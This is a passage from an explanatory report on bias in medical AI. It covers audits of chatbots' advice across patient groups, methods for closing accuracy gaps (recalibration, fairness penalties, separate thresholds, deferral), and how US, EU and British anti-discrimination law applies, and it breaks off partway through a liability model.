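Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of groups. Omar, Levartovsky and their colleagues found some of their clearest effects for homelessness and low income, which Young and Matthews did not test. Young and Matthews cite another audit of emergency triage with a similar pattern. In that audit, homelessness, drug use and a psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not.

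Not all of these changes breach treatment parity. Homelessness may be a good clinical reason to ask about a patient's mental health, so the similarity standard has to specify whether homelessness may change mental health advice. Offering fewer scans to poorer patients with the same symptoms is much harder to defend.

The type of answer a test asks for also affects which differences it can find. Young and Matthews asked for a few fixed choices and a one-sentence explanation, which leaves little room for differences in tone or emphasis. Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*, had GPT-4 write 9,600 complete nursing plans for a heart patient who became angry after a nurse failed to insert a drip. The plans were 1.33 times as likely to cover pain management for older patients as for younger ones, and 10% less likely to suggest changes to the surroundings for low-income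 patients. A test of yes-or-no answers could not have found these differences, though this was only one scenario and some differences by age may be sensible.

Young and Matthews note that GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated pain differently by race and sex on the same set of clinician-written cases. Training may also have removed the most obvious biases since then, but the shifts in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 show that some remain.

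Finally, the audits differed in how small an effect they could detect. With 705 X-rays, a shift affecting five patients in a hundred was highly significant. In the pain audit, a shift of the same size in opioid offers could go undetected and still fit within the ten-point margin, so the two results are compatible. For many kinds of advice, current models' recommendations may well differ by a few percentage points between races, which only large audits can detect.

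Both audits found much larger differences between models than between patients. On the 50 pain cases, one configuration recommended the higher opioid dose for 6% of white men and another for 93%. Two copies of Gemma 3 12B differed by about 25 points when one ran on a local computer at lower numerical precision and the other on a company's servers. In the dental audit, Gemini diagnosed an impacted tooth in 85% of X-rays and Claude in 3%.

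These differences do not breach treatment parity if everyone uses the same model. They could breach it if clinics in poorer areas bought a cheaper model, and an audit of either model alone would not reveal the problem. A hospital also can't rely on an audit that ran the same model with different settings.

### When the same advice is wrong

A chatbot that ignored everything about a patient's group would pass all of these tests, but it would sometimes give dangerous advice. Kidney function is a simple example. Suppose a patient's blood creatinine is 1.3 milligrams per decilitre. The race-free equation of 2021 gives these estimates:

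| Patient | Estimated kidney function (eGFR) |
|---|---|
| White man aged 70 | 59 |
| Black man aged 70 | 59 |
| White woman aged 70 | 44 |
| White man aged 30 | 76 |

The chatbot should give the two men aged 70 the same estimate. If it also gives 59 for the woman, it overestimates her kidney function by a third and might suggest too high a dose of a drug that the kidneys clear.

Ancestry can matter as well. If a Black man's HbA1c looks low compared with his other blood sugar readings, a chatbot might reasonably suggest a test for G6PD deficiency.

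In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) define "difference awareness" as the ability to treat groups differently when there is good reason. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. Their own test has eight sets of 2,000 questions. In each set, half the questions require the model to distinguish between two groups, and half require it to treat them the same. One score measures how often the model makes a distinction when it should, and the other checks that it doesn't make one when it shouldn't.

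The questions cover subjects such as law, religion and jobs, so a medical designer would have to write new ones. The similarity standard is a good starting point, since it already lists which features may change each kind of advice. The results fall into four types:

| | Advice stays the same | Advice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Group should not matter | Passes | Breaches treatment parity |
| Group should matter | Misses a relevant difference | Passes if the new advice is right |

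The two rows need separate scores. A chatbot that always ignored the patient's group would score 100% on the first row and 0% on the second, and an average of 50% would hide that difference. Wang and colleagues also found that some common methods of reducing bias can make models worse at recognising real differences. A designer who tells a chatbot to ignore race and sex should therefore retest both rows.

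Recognising a difference is useful only if the difference is real. Zack and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-4 exaggerated links between diseases and demographic groups. According to Liu and colleagues, when Zack's team asked it to invent patients, it was much more likely to describe men, even for conditions about as common in women. In 2023, commercial chatbots also repeated discredited beliefs about physical differences between races. A chatbot that still raised estimates of kidney function for Black patients would be making an adjustment that American laboratories have abandoned.

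The question also needs a clear right answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same child, different risk*, asked seven chatbots which of two ten-year-olds was more likely to become obese if all other conditions were equal. They chose the poor child in 40 of 42 comparisons with a rich one. This could be sound statistics, since childhood obesity is linked to poverty, or it could be prejudice if diet, exercise and everything else really are equal. The question doesn't make clear which answer is right, so the result can't show whether the chatbots were unfair.

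### Testing accuracy with the same cases

An audit of sameness can't show whether the advice is any good. If each case has a known right answer, the auditor can use the same pairs to compare accuracy between groups. Here are three imaginary chatbots, each tested on 1,000 pairs of patients who differ only in group and should get the same advice:

| | Chatbot 1 | Chatbot 2 | Chatbot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
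| Right for both patients | 800 | 780 | 700 |
| Right only for the Group A patient | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Right only for the Group B patient | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong for both patients | 80 | 100 | 300 |
| Accuracy for Group A | 86% | 88% | 70% |
| Accuracy for Group B | 86% | 80% | 70% |
| Pairs with one right answer and one wrong | 12% | 12% | 0% |

Chatbot 1 meets accuracy parity in the strict sense, but in 12% of pairs it gives one patient the right advice and the other the wrong advice. Some of these differences may be noise, which the auditor can check by asking the same questions again. Chatbot 2 also gives one right and one wrong answer in 12% of pairs, but most of its errors affect Group B. Chatbot 3 may meet both standards, but it is the least accurate for both groups, so an auditor who looked only at the last row would choose the worst of the three.

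FairMedQA is one such test, with 4,806 paired questions based on 801 cases. Young and Matthews report that twelve models had accuracy gaps of 3 to 19 percentage points between groups. A gap of 19 points means at least 19% of the pairs had one right answer and one wrong one. A model can also be accurate overall and still give inconsistent answers. MedGemma 27B was the most accurate of the six models that Purkayastha and colleagues tested, at 87%, but it changed 16% of its answers when they added race and sex.

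Identical advice guarantees equal accuracy only on matched pairs like these, not for real patients, whose illnesses may look different. If an auditor describes a rash as it appears on white skin and changes only the patient's race, the chatbot may pass and still fail to recognise the rash as a Black patient would describe it. A chatbot that reassures both men with an HbA1c of 5.5% also passes the matched test but is wrong about one of them.

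The auditor also needs cases from real patients in each group, with diagnoses confirmed by a reliable test. If the chatbot gives matched patients different advice, the group label, name or writing style is changing that advice. If it gives them the same advice but is less accurate for one group of real patients, the auditor should look at how illnesses appear in that group, how its patients describe them and how reliable their test results are.

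## Reducing a gap in accuracy and counting who gains and loses

A system may be less accurate for one group of real patients even when its inputs are sound and its training target is right. The designer can then try, in roughly this order, better data, recalibration by group, a fairness penalty in training, separate thresholds, or deferral to a clinician. Better data comes first because it can help one group without hurting anyone, while penalties and separate thresholds often move errors from some patients to others.

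### More and better data

As Chen, Johansson and Sontag show in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), a gap in errors between two groups is the sum of three differences:

gap = difference in variance + difference in bias + difference in noise

Variance is error due to the particular sample of patients used in training, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Bias here is error from a model that is too simple for the pattern, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, and a more flexible model reduces it. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the same inputs, and only a new variable can reduce it. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can close the accuracy gap with the existing inputs unless it predicts worse than it could.

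To find out whether more patients would help, a developer can train the model on larger and larger samples and plot each group's error. The curve usually has this shape:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training patients, α and β describe how fast the error falls, and δ is the floor that more data can't lower. Suppose α is 2, β is 0.5 and the floor is 10% for both groups. The error is 11% for a group with 40,000 training patients and 15% for one with 1,600. Adding 4,800 patients from the smaller group would cut its error to 12.5%. But if that group's floor were 14%, the developer would need a better test or another input to get its error below that.

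Chen and colleagues first tried this on census data, predicting who had a high income. The gap in false negative rates between men and women fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. They estimated that a gap of about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited data.

They then predicted deaths from the notes of 25,879 intensive care patients in Boston. More training data narrowed some of the gaps between ethnic groups. Sorting the notes by topic showed that the model did worst among cancer patients, where the error rate ranged from 12% in one ethnic group to 30% in another. A developer could start there when looking for new variables. Some of that range may be due to chance, though, since only 2.2% of all the patients were Asian and 3.4% Hispanic.

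In early tests by Chen and colleagues, training a separate model for each group raised the error rates for both groups, because each model was trained on data from fewer people.

Adding more data does not violate treatment parity, because one rule still applies to everyone. Adding a new variable does not violate it either, if the similarity standard allows that variable.

### Recalibration by group

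Recalibration replaces each score with the share of patients at that score who fell ill, calculated separately for each group. If 10% of Black patients with a score of 8% fall ill, their score becomes 10%. The ranking of patients within a group normally stays the same, so recalibration doesn't make a system better at telling that group's ill patients from its healthy ones.

Recalibrating by race, like using a race-aware equation, violates treatment parity if similarity between patients is measured by their records, but not if it is measured by their true risk.

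Stanford HAI's *Ensuring the Fairness of Algorithms that Predict Patient Disease Risk* (2022) describes a study that compared recalibration with "equalised odds", meaning equal false negative and false positive rates in every group. Agata Foryciarz and her colleagues used data on more than 25,000 people aged 40 to 79 to predict heart attacks and strokes in Black women, white women, Black men and white men. They built one model without adjustment, one recalibrated for each group, and one trained to equalise error rates. They checked the scores at 7.5% and 20%, the two main thresholds for statins in the US guideline of the time. Foryciarz explains in *The Meaning of Thresholds* (2021) that a statin's benefits outweighed its harms for patients whose risk was above the lower threshold.

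In the model with equalised error rates, a score of 7.5% corresponded to a true risk of about 4.2%, and a score of 20% to a true risk of about 44%. Doctors who followed the guideline would have given statins to people with too little to gain and failed to recommend intensive treatment to many people at high risk. The model's AUC hardly changed (0.822, against 0.827 without the adjustment), so a developer who checked only AUC would have missed the problem.

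After recalibration, a score of 7.5% matched true risk almost exactly, although false negative rates differed more between the groups than before. Recalibration did not help at a score of 20%, probably because few people had scores that high. For Black men, a score of 20% meant a true risk of about 17% before recalibration and about 27% afterwards, with wide uncertainty. A developer should therefore recalibrate only where each group has enough patients near the threshold, and check the result on new patients.

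### A fairness penalty in training

A model normally learns by making its prediction error as small as possible. A fairness penalty adds a second term:

quantity to minimise = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The developer chooses which gap to measure and how much weight, λ, to give it. A larger λ allows more prediction error in order to make the gap smaller.

In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) measured how much model performance suffers when training penalizes differences between groups. They used records of 198,644 Stanford hospital patients, 8.1 million people in an insurance database and 26,170 intensive care patients. The models predicted outcomes such as death, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. For each of 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient attribute (race, sex or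 age), the researchers tried six penalties, each at ten strengths.

Penalties on unequal error rates made the models less accurate for every group, with few exceptions, and the drop in accuracy grew with the penalty's strength, λ. The models generally became less well calibrated too. In one case, the strongest penalty left a wider gap in error rates between men and women than the ordinary model had.

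The main exception was a penalty that pushed all racial groups towards the same distribution of scores. It raised the AUC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69 in the readmission model. This gain is encouraging, but the test set included only about 45 Black patients who had been readmitted. Pfohl and colleagues also note that a strict limit on the gap might reduce accuracy less than a penalty would.

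Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* that a penalty requires patients' group only during training. The finished model can therefore be group-blind, though it may still rely on proxies, like hair length in the hiring example. Hsu and colleagues also cite research in which the same person got very different predictions depending on whether a penalty was used in training or the scores were adjusted afterwards, even though both methods targeted the same fairness measure.

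### Whether a repair lasts at a new hospital

Models that read medical images have given better results than the models in the penalty study, at least at first. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. Each was trained to detect one of three conditions or the absence of any abnormality. An ordinary model's false negative rate for enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Several training methods closed this gap with almost no loss in AUC. This may be partly because image models use signs of age or race as shortcuts, which they can unlearn without losing much medical information. But among the models that detected normal X-rays, those with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration.

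Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were accurate in Boston were usually accurate elsewhere too, but the fairest ones in Boston often did not stay fair. In five of 16 combinations of finding and patient attribute, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, fairness in Boston had only a weak positive correlation with fairness elsewhere.

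The study's preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), tests one model at Stanford and then in Boston. At Stanford, the model wrongly cleared ill men and ill women about equally often. In Boston, the rate of this error was 0.8 points higher for men and 3.9 points higher for women.

Across 42 such tests, Yang and colleagues got smaller gaps at new sites when they chose the model whose internal features revealed least about a patient's group than when they chose the model with the smallest gap at the original site. This is a useful rule of thumb but not a guarantee. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) argues that removing information about a patient's group is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, and may require the model to treat groups differently.

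*Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026) suggests why equal error rates can be fragile. It proves that, for a common type of model, the gap in scores between groups is the sum of the gaps in each feature's contribution. If one feature raises Group A's scores by ten points compared with Group B's, and another lowers them by ten, the total gap is zero. Different scanners at another hospital could affect one of those features more than the other, and the groups' scores would then differ.

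*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) proposes a more targeted penalty, which acts at each training step on the age, sex or race groups with the most extreme errors. The penalty narrowed the gaps in error rates on two sets of medical images with little effect on AUC. But according to the paper, AUC can hide important differences at the threshold a hospital uses, so some groups could have done worse even though AUC barely changed.

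A hospital therefore has to repeat the comparison on its own patients. *The Case for Local AI Development* goes further and recommends building systems locally, based on experience with software for detecting tuberculosis and silicosis in former miners in southern Africa.

### Separate thresholds, step by step

The fourth repair leaves the model alone and changes what happens to its scores. Suppose a system recommends a scan to everyone with a score of at least 20%. Its scores are exactly right in both groups:

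| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 patients, 60 ill | 50 patients, 30 ill |
| 20% | 100 patients, 20 ill | 100 patients, 20 ill |
| 10% | 50 patients, 5 ill | 100 patients, 10 ill |
| 2% | 750 patients, 15 ill | 750 patients, 15 ill |

The system misses 20 of the 100 ill patients in Group A (20%) and 25 of the 75 in Group B (33%). Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, give a method for closing such a gap:

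1. Take patients whose outcomes are known, and calculate each group's false negative and false positive rates at every possible threshold.
2. Choose the false negative rate that both groups should have, by weighing missed patients against false alarms. Here it is 20%.
3. Find the threshold that gives each group this rate. Group A keeps its threshold of 20%, and Group B's falls to 10%.
4. When a new patient arrives, look up the patient's group and apply its threshold.

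The system now misses 15 of the 75 ill patients in Group B, or 20%. But the 100 patients in Group B with a score of 10% get a scan, while the 50 patients in Group A with the same score do not. Because the scores are accurate, these patients have the same risk, so the change breaches treatment parity even if the similarity metric compares true risk.

The change may not even help Group B. Of its 100 newly flagged patients, 10 are ill and 90 are healthy. If missing a patient is as harmful as four false alarms, as in the earlier example with a 20% threshold, the change prevents 40 units of harm and causes 90. If missing a patient is bad enough to justify a scan at 10% risk, the patients in Group A at 10% risk should be scanned too.

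Separate thresholds are easier to defend when they correct scores that are wrong for one group. In Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail*, Nigam Shah, who worked on the penalty study, gives the example of the pooled cohort equations, which overestimate heart risk in East Asian patients. Doctors often use a different cut-off for these patients, and Shah sees nothing wrong with that. Recalibrating the scores would make the same correction. Neither method works well when one group's readings are also more scattered, as the attempt to set a separate oximeter threshold for Black patients showed.

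Equalising both error rates is harder. Hardt and colleagues show that it may require flagging patients at random, with a fixed probability, when their scores fall between two thresholds. The result can be no better than the best achievable for the group that the scores predict worst. In the example, Group B's false positive rate is now 21%. To match that rate while keeping its own false negative rate at 20%, Group A would have about 185 false alarms instead of 120, and no more ill patients would be found. Chen and colleagues consider such randomised corrections unethical in clinical work.

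Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores to estimate how much profit a lender would lose by meeting different fairness criteria. A single threshold for all groups gave the lender 99.3% of the maximum profit. Giving everyone who would repay an equal chance of a loan reduced this to 92.8%, and equalising both error rates reduced it to 80.2%. They see the loss as a useful incentive, since the lender can recover it by predicting better for the worse-served groups. The incentive is weaker in medicine, where much of the loss falls on patients through missed illness and needless tests. Hardt and colleagues advise using the method only when better inputs and more data are no longer an option.

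### Deferral to a clinician

The system can also decline to advise when it is likely to be wrong, and leave the decision to a clinician. Shah thinks hospitals should consider human oversight alongside technical repairs, and be ready to drop the tool.

Deferral meets treatment parity if the same rule decides who is referred in both groups. In the example, a clinician might see everyone with a score of 10% or 20%, or 150 patients in Group A and 200 in Group B. More patients in Group B would then wait for an appointment.

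Whether patients get better advice depends on the clinician, and doctors corrected very little of the bias in the care programme based on predicted cost. An evaluator should therefore measure, for each group, the errors that the system and the clinician make together.

### Levelling down

A repair can close a gap without helping anyone. Levelling down means making the system worse for the better-served group without improving it for the other. Here are four ways of using the scores in the example:

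| Rule | Ill patients missed, Group A | Ill patients missed, Group B | False alarms, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 20% for everyone | 20 (20%) | 25 (33%) | 120 and 100 |
| The same, but ignore one in six of Group A's flags at random | 33 (33%) | 25 (33%) | 100 and 100 |
| Threshold of 20% for Group A and 10% for Group B | 20 (20%) | 15 (20%) | 120 and 190 |
| Threshold of 10% for everyone | 15 (15%) | 15 (20%) | 165 and 190 |

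The second rule is an example of levelling down, because it misses 13 more ill patients in Group A and finds no more in Group B. Yet a developer who looks only at the gap in false negative rates would consider it as good as the third rule, because both reduce the gap to zero. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) blames levelling down on measuring fairness only by the difference between groups.

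The penalty study is the best evidence that the problem occurs in medicine, because predictions became less accurate for most groups. But the problem is not inevitable. *Distribution-aware Fairness Learning in Medical Image Segmentation From A Control-Theoretic Perspective* (2025) tested a model that outlines parts of the eye in images. For Black patients, its outlines matched the correct ones better than those of two earlier fairness methods, with overlap scores of 0.776 against 0.743 and 0.733 on a scale from 0 to 1. Results for white patients stayed the same or improved.

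Designers can avoid levelling down by choosing a different goal:

- **Set a minimum.** Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum standard for every group. If the system must find at least 80% of ill patients in each group, the third and fourth rules pass and the first two fail.
- **Improve the worst-off group.** The designer picks the system whose worst result for any group is best. *MEDFAIR* (2022), a comparison of fairness methods for medical images, suggests that this may suit diagnosis better than equal accuracy does.
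- **Harm no group.** Under "positive-sum fairness", the designer accepts a change only if no group does worse, even if the gap widens. Suppose a new model cuts the false negative rate from 20% to 10% in Group A and from 33% to 30% in Group B. The gap grows from 13 points to 20, but both groups are better off.

The last goal depends on what counts as harm. The fourth rule in the table finds more ill patients in both groups and gives the same advice to everyone with the same score, but it also causes 135 more false alarms. A designer who counts those as harm would have to reject it.

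### When care is scarce

Suppose the clinic can do only 350 scans, the number of patients flagged at 20%. Any extra scan for Group B means one fewer for Group A. To equalise the false negative rates, the clinic would have to move 40 scans from Group A patients at 20% risk to Group B patients at 10% risk. It would then miss 28% of ill patients in each group.

Group B gains what Group A loses, so this is not levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues object mainly to losses that don't benefit the other group. *MEDFAIR* likewise considers equality between groups important when patients compete for limited intensive care places. A rule against harming any group would block every such transfer, however unfair the original allocation was.

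Still, the transfer in this example means that eight ill patients in Group A lose their scans and four in Group B gain them, so the clinic misses four more ill patients in total. The argument for a transfer is much stronger when the scores are wrong about patients' need, as they were in that care programme. When the scores are right, someone has to decide whether equality between the groups justifies four more missed diagnoses.

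### What a reviewer should ask for

Many studies don't give reviewers enough information to judge whether a gap in accuracy shrank or who gained and lost. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* cites a review in which fewer than a quarter of 20 studies reported any measure of fairness.

A developer who has repaired a gap should report the errors in each group before and after, with confidence intervals, using patients who played no part in designing the repair. The report should count the patients who gained a recommendation separately from those who lost one. If a new model adds 30 flags and removes 30 others, the totals stay the same even though 60 patients get different advice. It should also show how each group's patients with the same score are treated. For the clinic with 350 scans, the table would look like this:

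| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 1,000, of whom 100 are ill | 1,000, of whom 75 are ill |
| Ill patients missed, before and after | 20 → 28 | 25 → 21 |
| False negative rate | 20% → 28% | 33% → 28% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 120 → 88 | 100 → 136 |
| False positive rate | 13% → 10% | 11% → 15% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% → 45% | 33% → 28% |
| Patients who gained a scan | 0 | 40, of whom 4 are ill |
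| Patients who lost a scan | 40, of whom 8 are ill | 0 |
| Patients with a score of 20% who get a scan | 60 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Patients with a score of 10% who get a scan | 0 of 50 | 40 of 100 |

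## What anti-discrimination law requires of medical AI

Using separate thresholds or recalibration for each racial group makes a patient's advice depend partly on race, which anti-discrimination law often forbids. But a hospital that does not correct an accuracy gap may also break the law in some countries.

American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment (deciding by group) from disparate impact (applying a neutral rule that burdens one group without good enough reason). Disparate treatment roughly corresponds to a breach of treatment parity, and disparate impact to a breach of accuracy parity. A single HbA1c cut-off of 5.7% is neutral, but it misses more Black men because more of them have G6PD deficiency. Using a lower cut-off only for Black men would be disparate treatment.

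In a typical disparate-impact case, the claimant first shows that a particular rule harms one group disproportionately. The defendant must then justify the rule. Even if the defendant succeeds, the claimant can win by showing that another rule would serve the same purpose with less harm. The care programme score trained on cost would have been vulnerable at that last step, because a version trained on chronic conditions selected many more Black patients and found avoidable costs almost as well.

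### Where the match fails

Treatment parity requires only that similar patients get the same advice, whereas disparate treatment depends on the reason for a decision. If a score that doesn't use group membership leads to different advice for two equally ill patients, it can breach treatment parity, but it is usually not disparate treatment. A chatbot that changes its advice when the patient's name suggests a different race is harder to classify, because the advice depends on race even though nobody intended it to.

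Disparate impact also corresponds only loosely to accuracy parity. Courts usually compare outcomes, such as the share of each group refused a service, which is closer to demographic parity. A gap in accuracy can be lawful if the hospital can justify it. Disparate impact can also make a system unlawful even if it predicts its target equally well for every group, as the cost-based score did.

### The US rule on decision tools

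Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health reform law of 2010, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. It builds on older civil rights laws, including Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour and national origin. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a rule on "patient care decision support tools" in 2024. The rule, 45 CFR 92.210, is short, and CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024) reproduces it in full. It has three parts:

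- **(a)** A covered organisation must not discriminate through its use of these tools.
- **(b)** It must make reasonable efforts to identify uses of tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- **(c)** For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The wider regulation, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024), defines a tool as anything, automated or not, that a covered organisation uses to support clinical decisions, so the definition includes both flowcharts and neural networks. The regulation applies to recipients of federal health funding, HHS itself and the insurance marketplaces. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), it covers any provider that receives Medicare payments.

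The rule does not bind developers who receive no such funding, so it probably does not cover a company whose chatbot answers patients directly. It does cover a hospital that uses the same chatbot to help choose treatments.

Part (b) has a gap, because a tool can be racially biased without any input that measures race. But most risk scores use age or sex, which is enough to bring them under part (b), and part (c) refers to the risk of discrimination in general. If that includes every kind of discrimination, a hospital using the cost-based score, which included age and sex, would have had to consider racial bias too, though HHS might read the rule more narrowly. The ban in part (a) applies whatever the inputs are.

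### What counts as reasonable efforts

HHS discussed the phrase at length when it published the rule. The department's civil rights office issued a shorter guide in a 2025 letter, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*. The letter dates from the last days of the Biden administration, so the regulation is a safer guide to what HHS will enforce now.

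The letter does not prescribe specific steps. The office would judge each case by the organisation's size and resources, what was known about the tool at the time, and whether the organisation had a process for evaluating tools. It would also consider whether the organisation used the tool as its developer intended or had customised it. A large hospital with an IT department would have to do more than a small practice.

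A hospital could identify risks by reading published research and asking vendors which inputs their tools use. If a vendor won't answer, the hospital could run a simple counterfactual audit to test whether the output changes with the patient's recorded race. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* that a hospital doesn't have to obtain the developer's training data. The hospital could reduce the risks by training staff, letting clinicians override the tool, auditing results in practice or stopping use of the tool.

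The rule does not ban race as an input, but the letter calls race "more suspect" than age, which more often has a clinical purpose. One of its examples is the old kidney equation. A hospital that still uses it must make reasonable efforts to ensure that patients marked "Black" don't lose referrals or transplant listings they would have received if marked "non-Black". This is treatment parity in a narrow sense, because the comparison changes only the race label. The requirement does not address which equation estimates kidney function more accurately.

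The pulse oximeter, another of the letter's examples, has no race input, so it fits awkwardly under part (b). The letter suggests teaching staff that the device's readings may be falsely high in patients of colour and having them check other signs of breathing trouble.

### The rule in December 2026

The decision-tool rule was still in place on 16 July 2026, when the official text listed May 2025 as the deadline for organisations to comply with parts (b) and (c). A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation in October 2025, but the ruling concerned gender identity, according to a notice from HHS (2026).

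The larger change is to disparate impact. An executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Justice Department removed that liability from its Title VI rules in December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), and HHS did the same on 23 July 2026, with immediate effect. The legal argument rests on *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), in which the Supreme Court said that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, as another agency noted in its own rule (Federal Register, 2026).

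According to LeadingAge, an association of providers of care for older people, the provisions HHS removed from its Title VI rules include the ban on criteria that have a discriminatory effect by race. The Section 1557 regulation requires hospitals to follow the specific prohibitions in those rules, so it no longer applies an effects-based ban on racial discrimination to them through that requirement. The removal does not extend to age or disability.

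Courts have not settled whether Section 1557 bans disparate impact by itself. In *CVS v. Doe*, people with HIV challenged an insurance plan that required them to get their medicines by post, which meant they lost contact with a pharmacist and risked having their condition exposed. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without answering the question (CHLPI, 2025).

HHS argues that effects-based rules pushed organisations into balancing results by race to avoid investigation. The National Health Law Program (NHeLP), which opposed the Justice Department's change, replies that these rules let patients challenge delays and poorer access to care without proving intent. For medical AI, NHeLP's argument is stronger when the fault lies in an input or a training target. A developer who trains a score on cost may never think about race, so there is no intent to prove. HHS's worry is more reasonable when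 a designer equalises error rates by giving different advice to patients with the same true risk.

HHS says it will still treat statistical disparities, along with other facts, as evidence of intentional discrimination. A hospital that ignores a large disparity may therefore still have to explain why.

Hospitals will also have less information about their tools. Since January 2025, certified health record software that offers a predictive tool has had to come with 31 facts about that tool, including its training data and performance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a federal rule completed in October removes this requirement. According to the official text, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of the rule takes effect on 27 December, 60 days after publication. Hospitals that want these facts should require them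 in their contracts with vendors.

### European and British law

European Union and British law call disparate treatment "direct discrimination" and disparate impact "indirect discrimination". The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, which covers healthcare, forbids a neutral rule that puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a similar test. Under either test, a patient could challenge a score like the cost-based one without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. British public bodies, including NHS hospitals, must also consider the effects on equality when they make decisions such as which AI system to buy.

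The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers as well. AI in a medical device is generally high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. Developers of high-risk systems must use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the intended patients, and must look for and reduce biases that could harm health or cause unlawful discrimination. They may process sensitive data such as ethnicity, with safeguards, where strictly necessary to find and correct these biases. The system must also be accurate enough for its purpose, but these duties do not require it to be equally accurate for all groups. The instructions must state its accuracy, including for specific groups where appropriate.

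The Act as passed applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones that date to 2 August 2028. Developers should check the amended text before relying on the later date. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act and regulates medical AI mainly through its medical device rules.

### A separate threshold for Black patients

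Suppose an AI system uses the oximeter thresholds that nearly closed the detection gap in the American intensive care data. It calls for an arterial blood test when the reading is below 90.5% in Black patients and below 88.5% in everyone else. If a Black patient and a white patient both have a reading of 89.5%, only the Black patient gets the test.

| Law | In favour of the separate threshold | Against it |
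|---|---|---|
| US decision-tool rule | Hospitals must try to reduce the risk of discrimination, and the 2025 letter names oximeters | The ban on discrimination protects the white patient too |
| Section 1557 regulation on voluntary action | Hospitals may take steps to overcome limited participation by one group | Those steps must be "nondiscriminatory" |
| HHS's Title VI rules | Until July 2026, they allowed special consideration of race for underserved groups | HHS has removed that permission, and intentional discrimination is still banned |
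| EU and British law | Both leave room for some positive action against disadvantage | Direct racial discrimination has no general defence of justification |

The hospital's best argument is that the two patients are not alike, because the same reading means a higher risk of dangerously low oxygen for the Black patient. British law compares only people whose circumstances do not differ materially, and the EU directive refers to people in comparable situations, so the hospital could make this argument under either.

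The hospital's use of race would probably be unlawful in the United States. Under Title VI, a racial classification must serve a compelling purpose and fit that purpose very closely, and in 2023 the Supreme Court found that race-conscious admissions at Harvard failed this test. Race is a poor measure of skin tone, and the hospital has alternatives, such as raising the threshold for everyone. HHS is also enforcing these laws. In September 2026, it found that admissions at Duke's medical school violated both Title VI and Section 1557, although that case did not concern clinical tools (HHS, 2026).

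A separate threshold is even harder to defend when the scores are already accurate and its only purpose is to equalise false negative rates, because the hospital can't argue that patients with the same score have different risks. A separate threshold by age is much easier to defend, at least in Britain, where a provider can justify direct age discrimination if it is proportionate.

### How liability could change the tools

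The US rule binds those who use a tool, but the developer determines how accurate it is for each group. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *Algorithm Design and Physician Liability*, use an economic model to work out how the two would respond to liability. These are its main assumptions:

- Each patient needs one of two treatments, and only one of them helps. The doctor begins with an estimate of which is right, and is equally uncertain about both groups on average.
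- The AI is right more than half the time, and the doctor knows its accuracy for each group.
- The developer earns a fee whenever a doctor uses the AI. Raising accuracy to ρ costs κ(ρ − ½)², and κ is higher for Group B, the disadvantaged group.
- Using the AI costs the patient something and earns the doctor revenue. The doctor cares about the patient's health, but also about revenue and liability.
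- The doctor is liable only after following wrong advice for a Group B patient from a tool that is less accurate for Group B. If accuracy is equal, this liability disappears.

The doctor uses the AI only in uncertain cases, where its advice could change the decision. If the benefit of the right treatment is 1, the share of Group B patients for whom the doctor uses it is:

share = (2ρ − 1) − 2(1 − ρ)L − 2k

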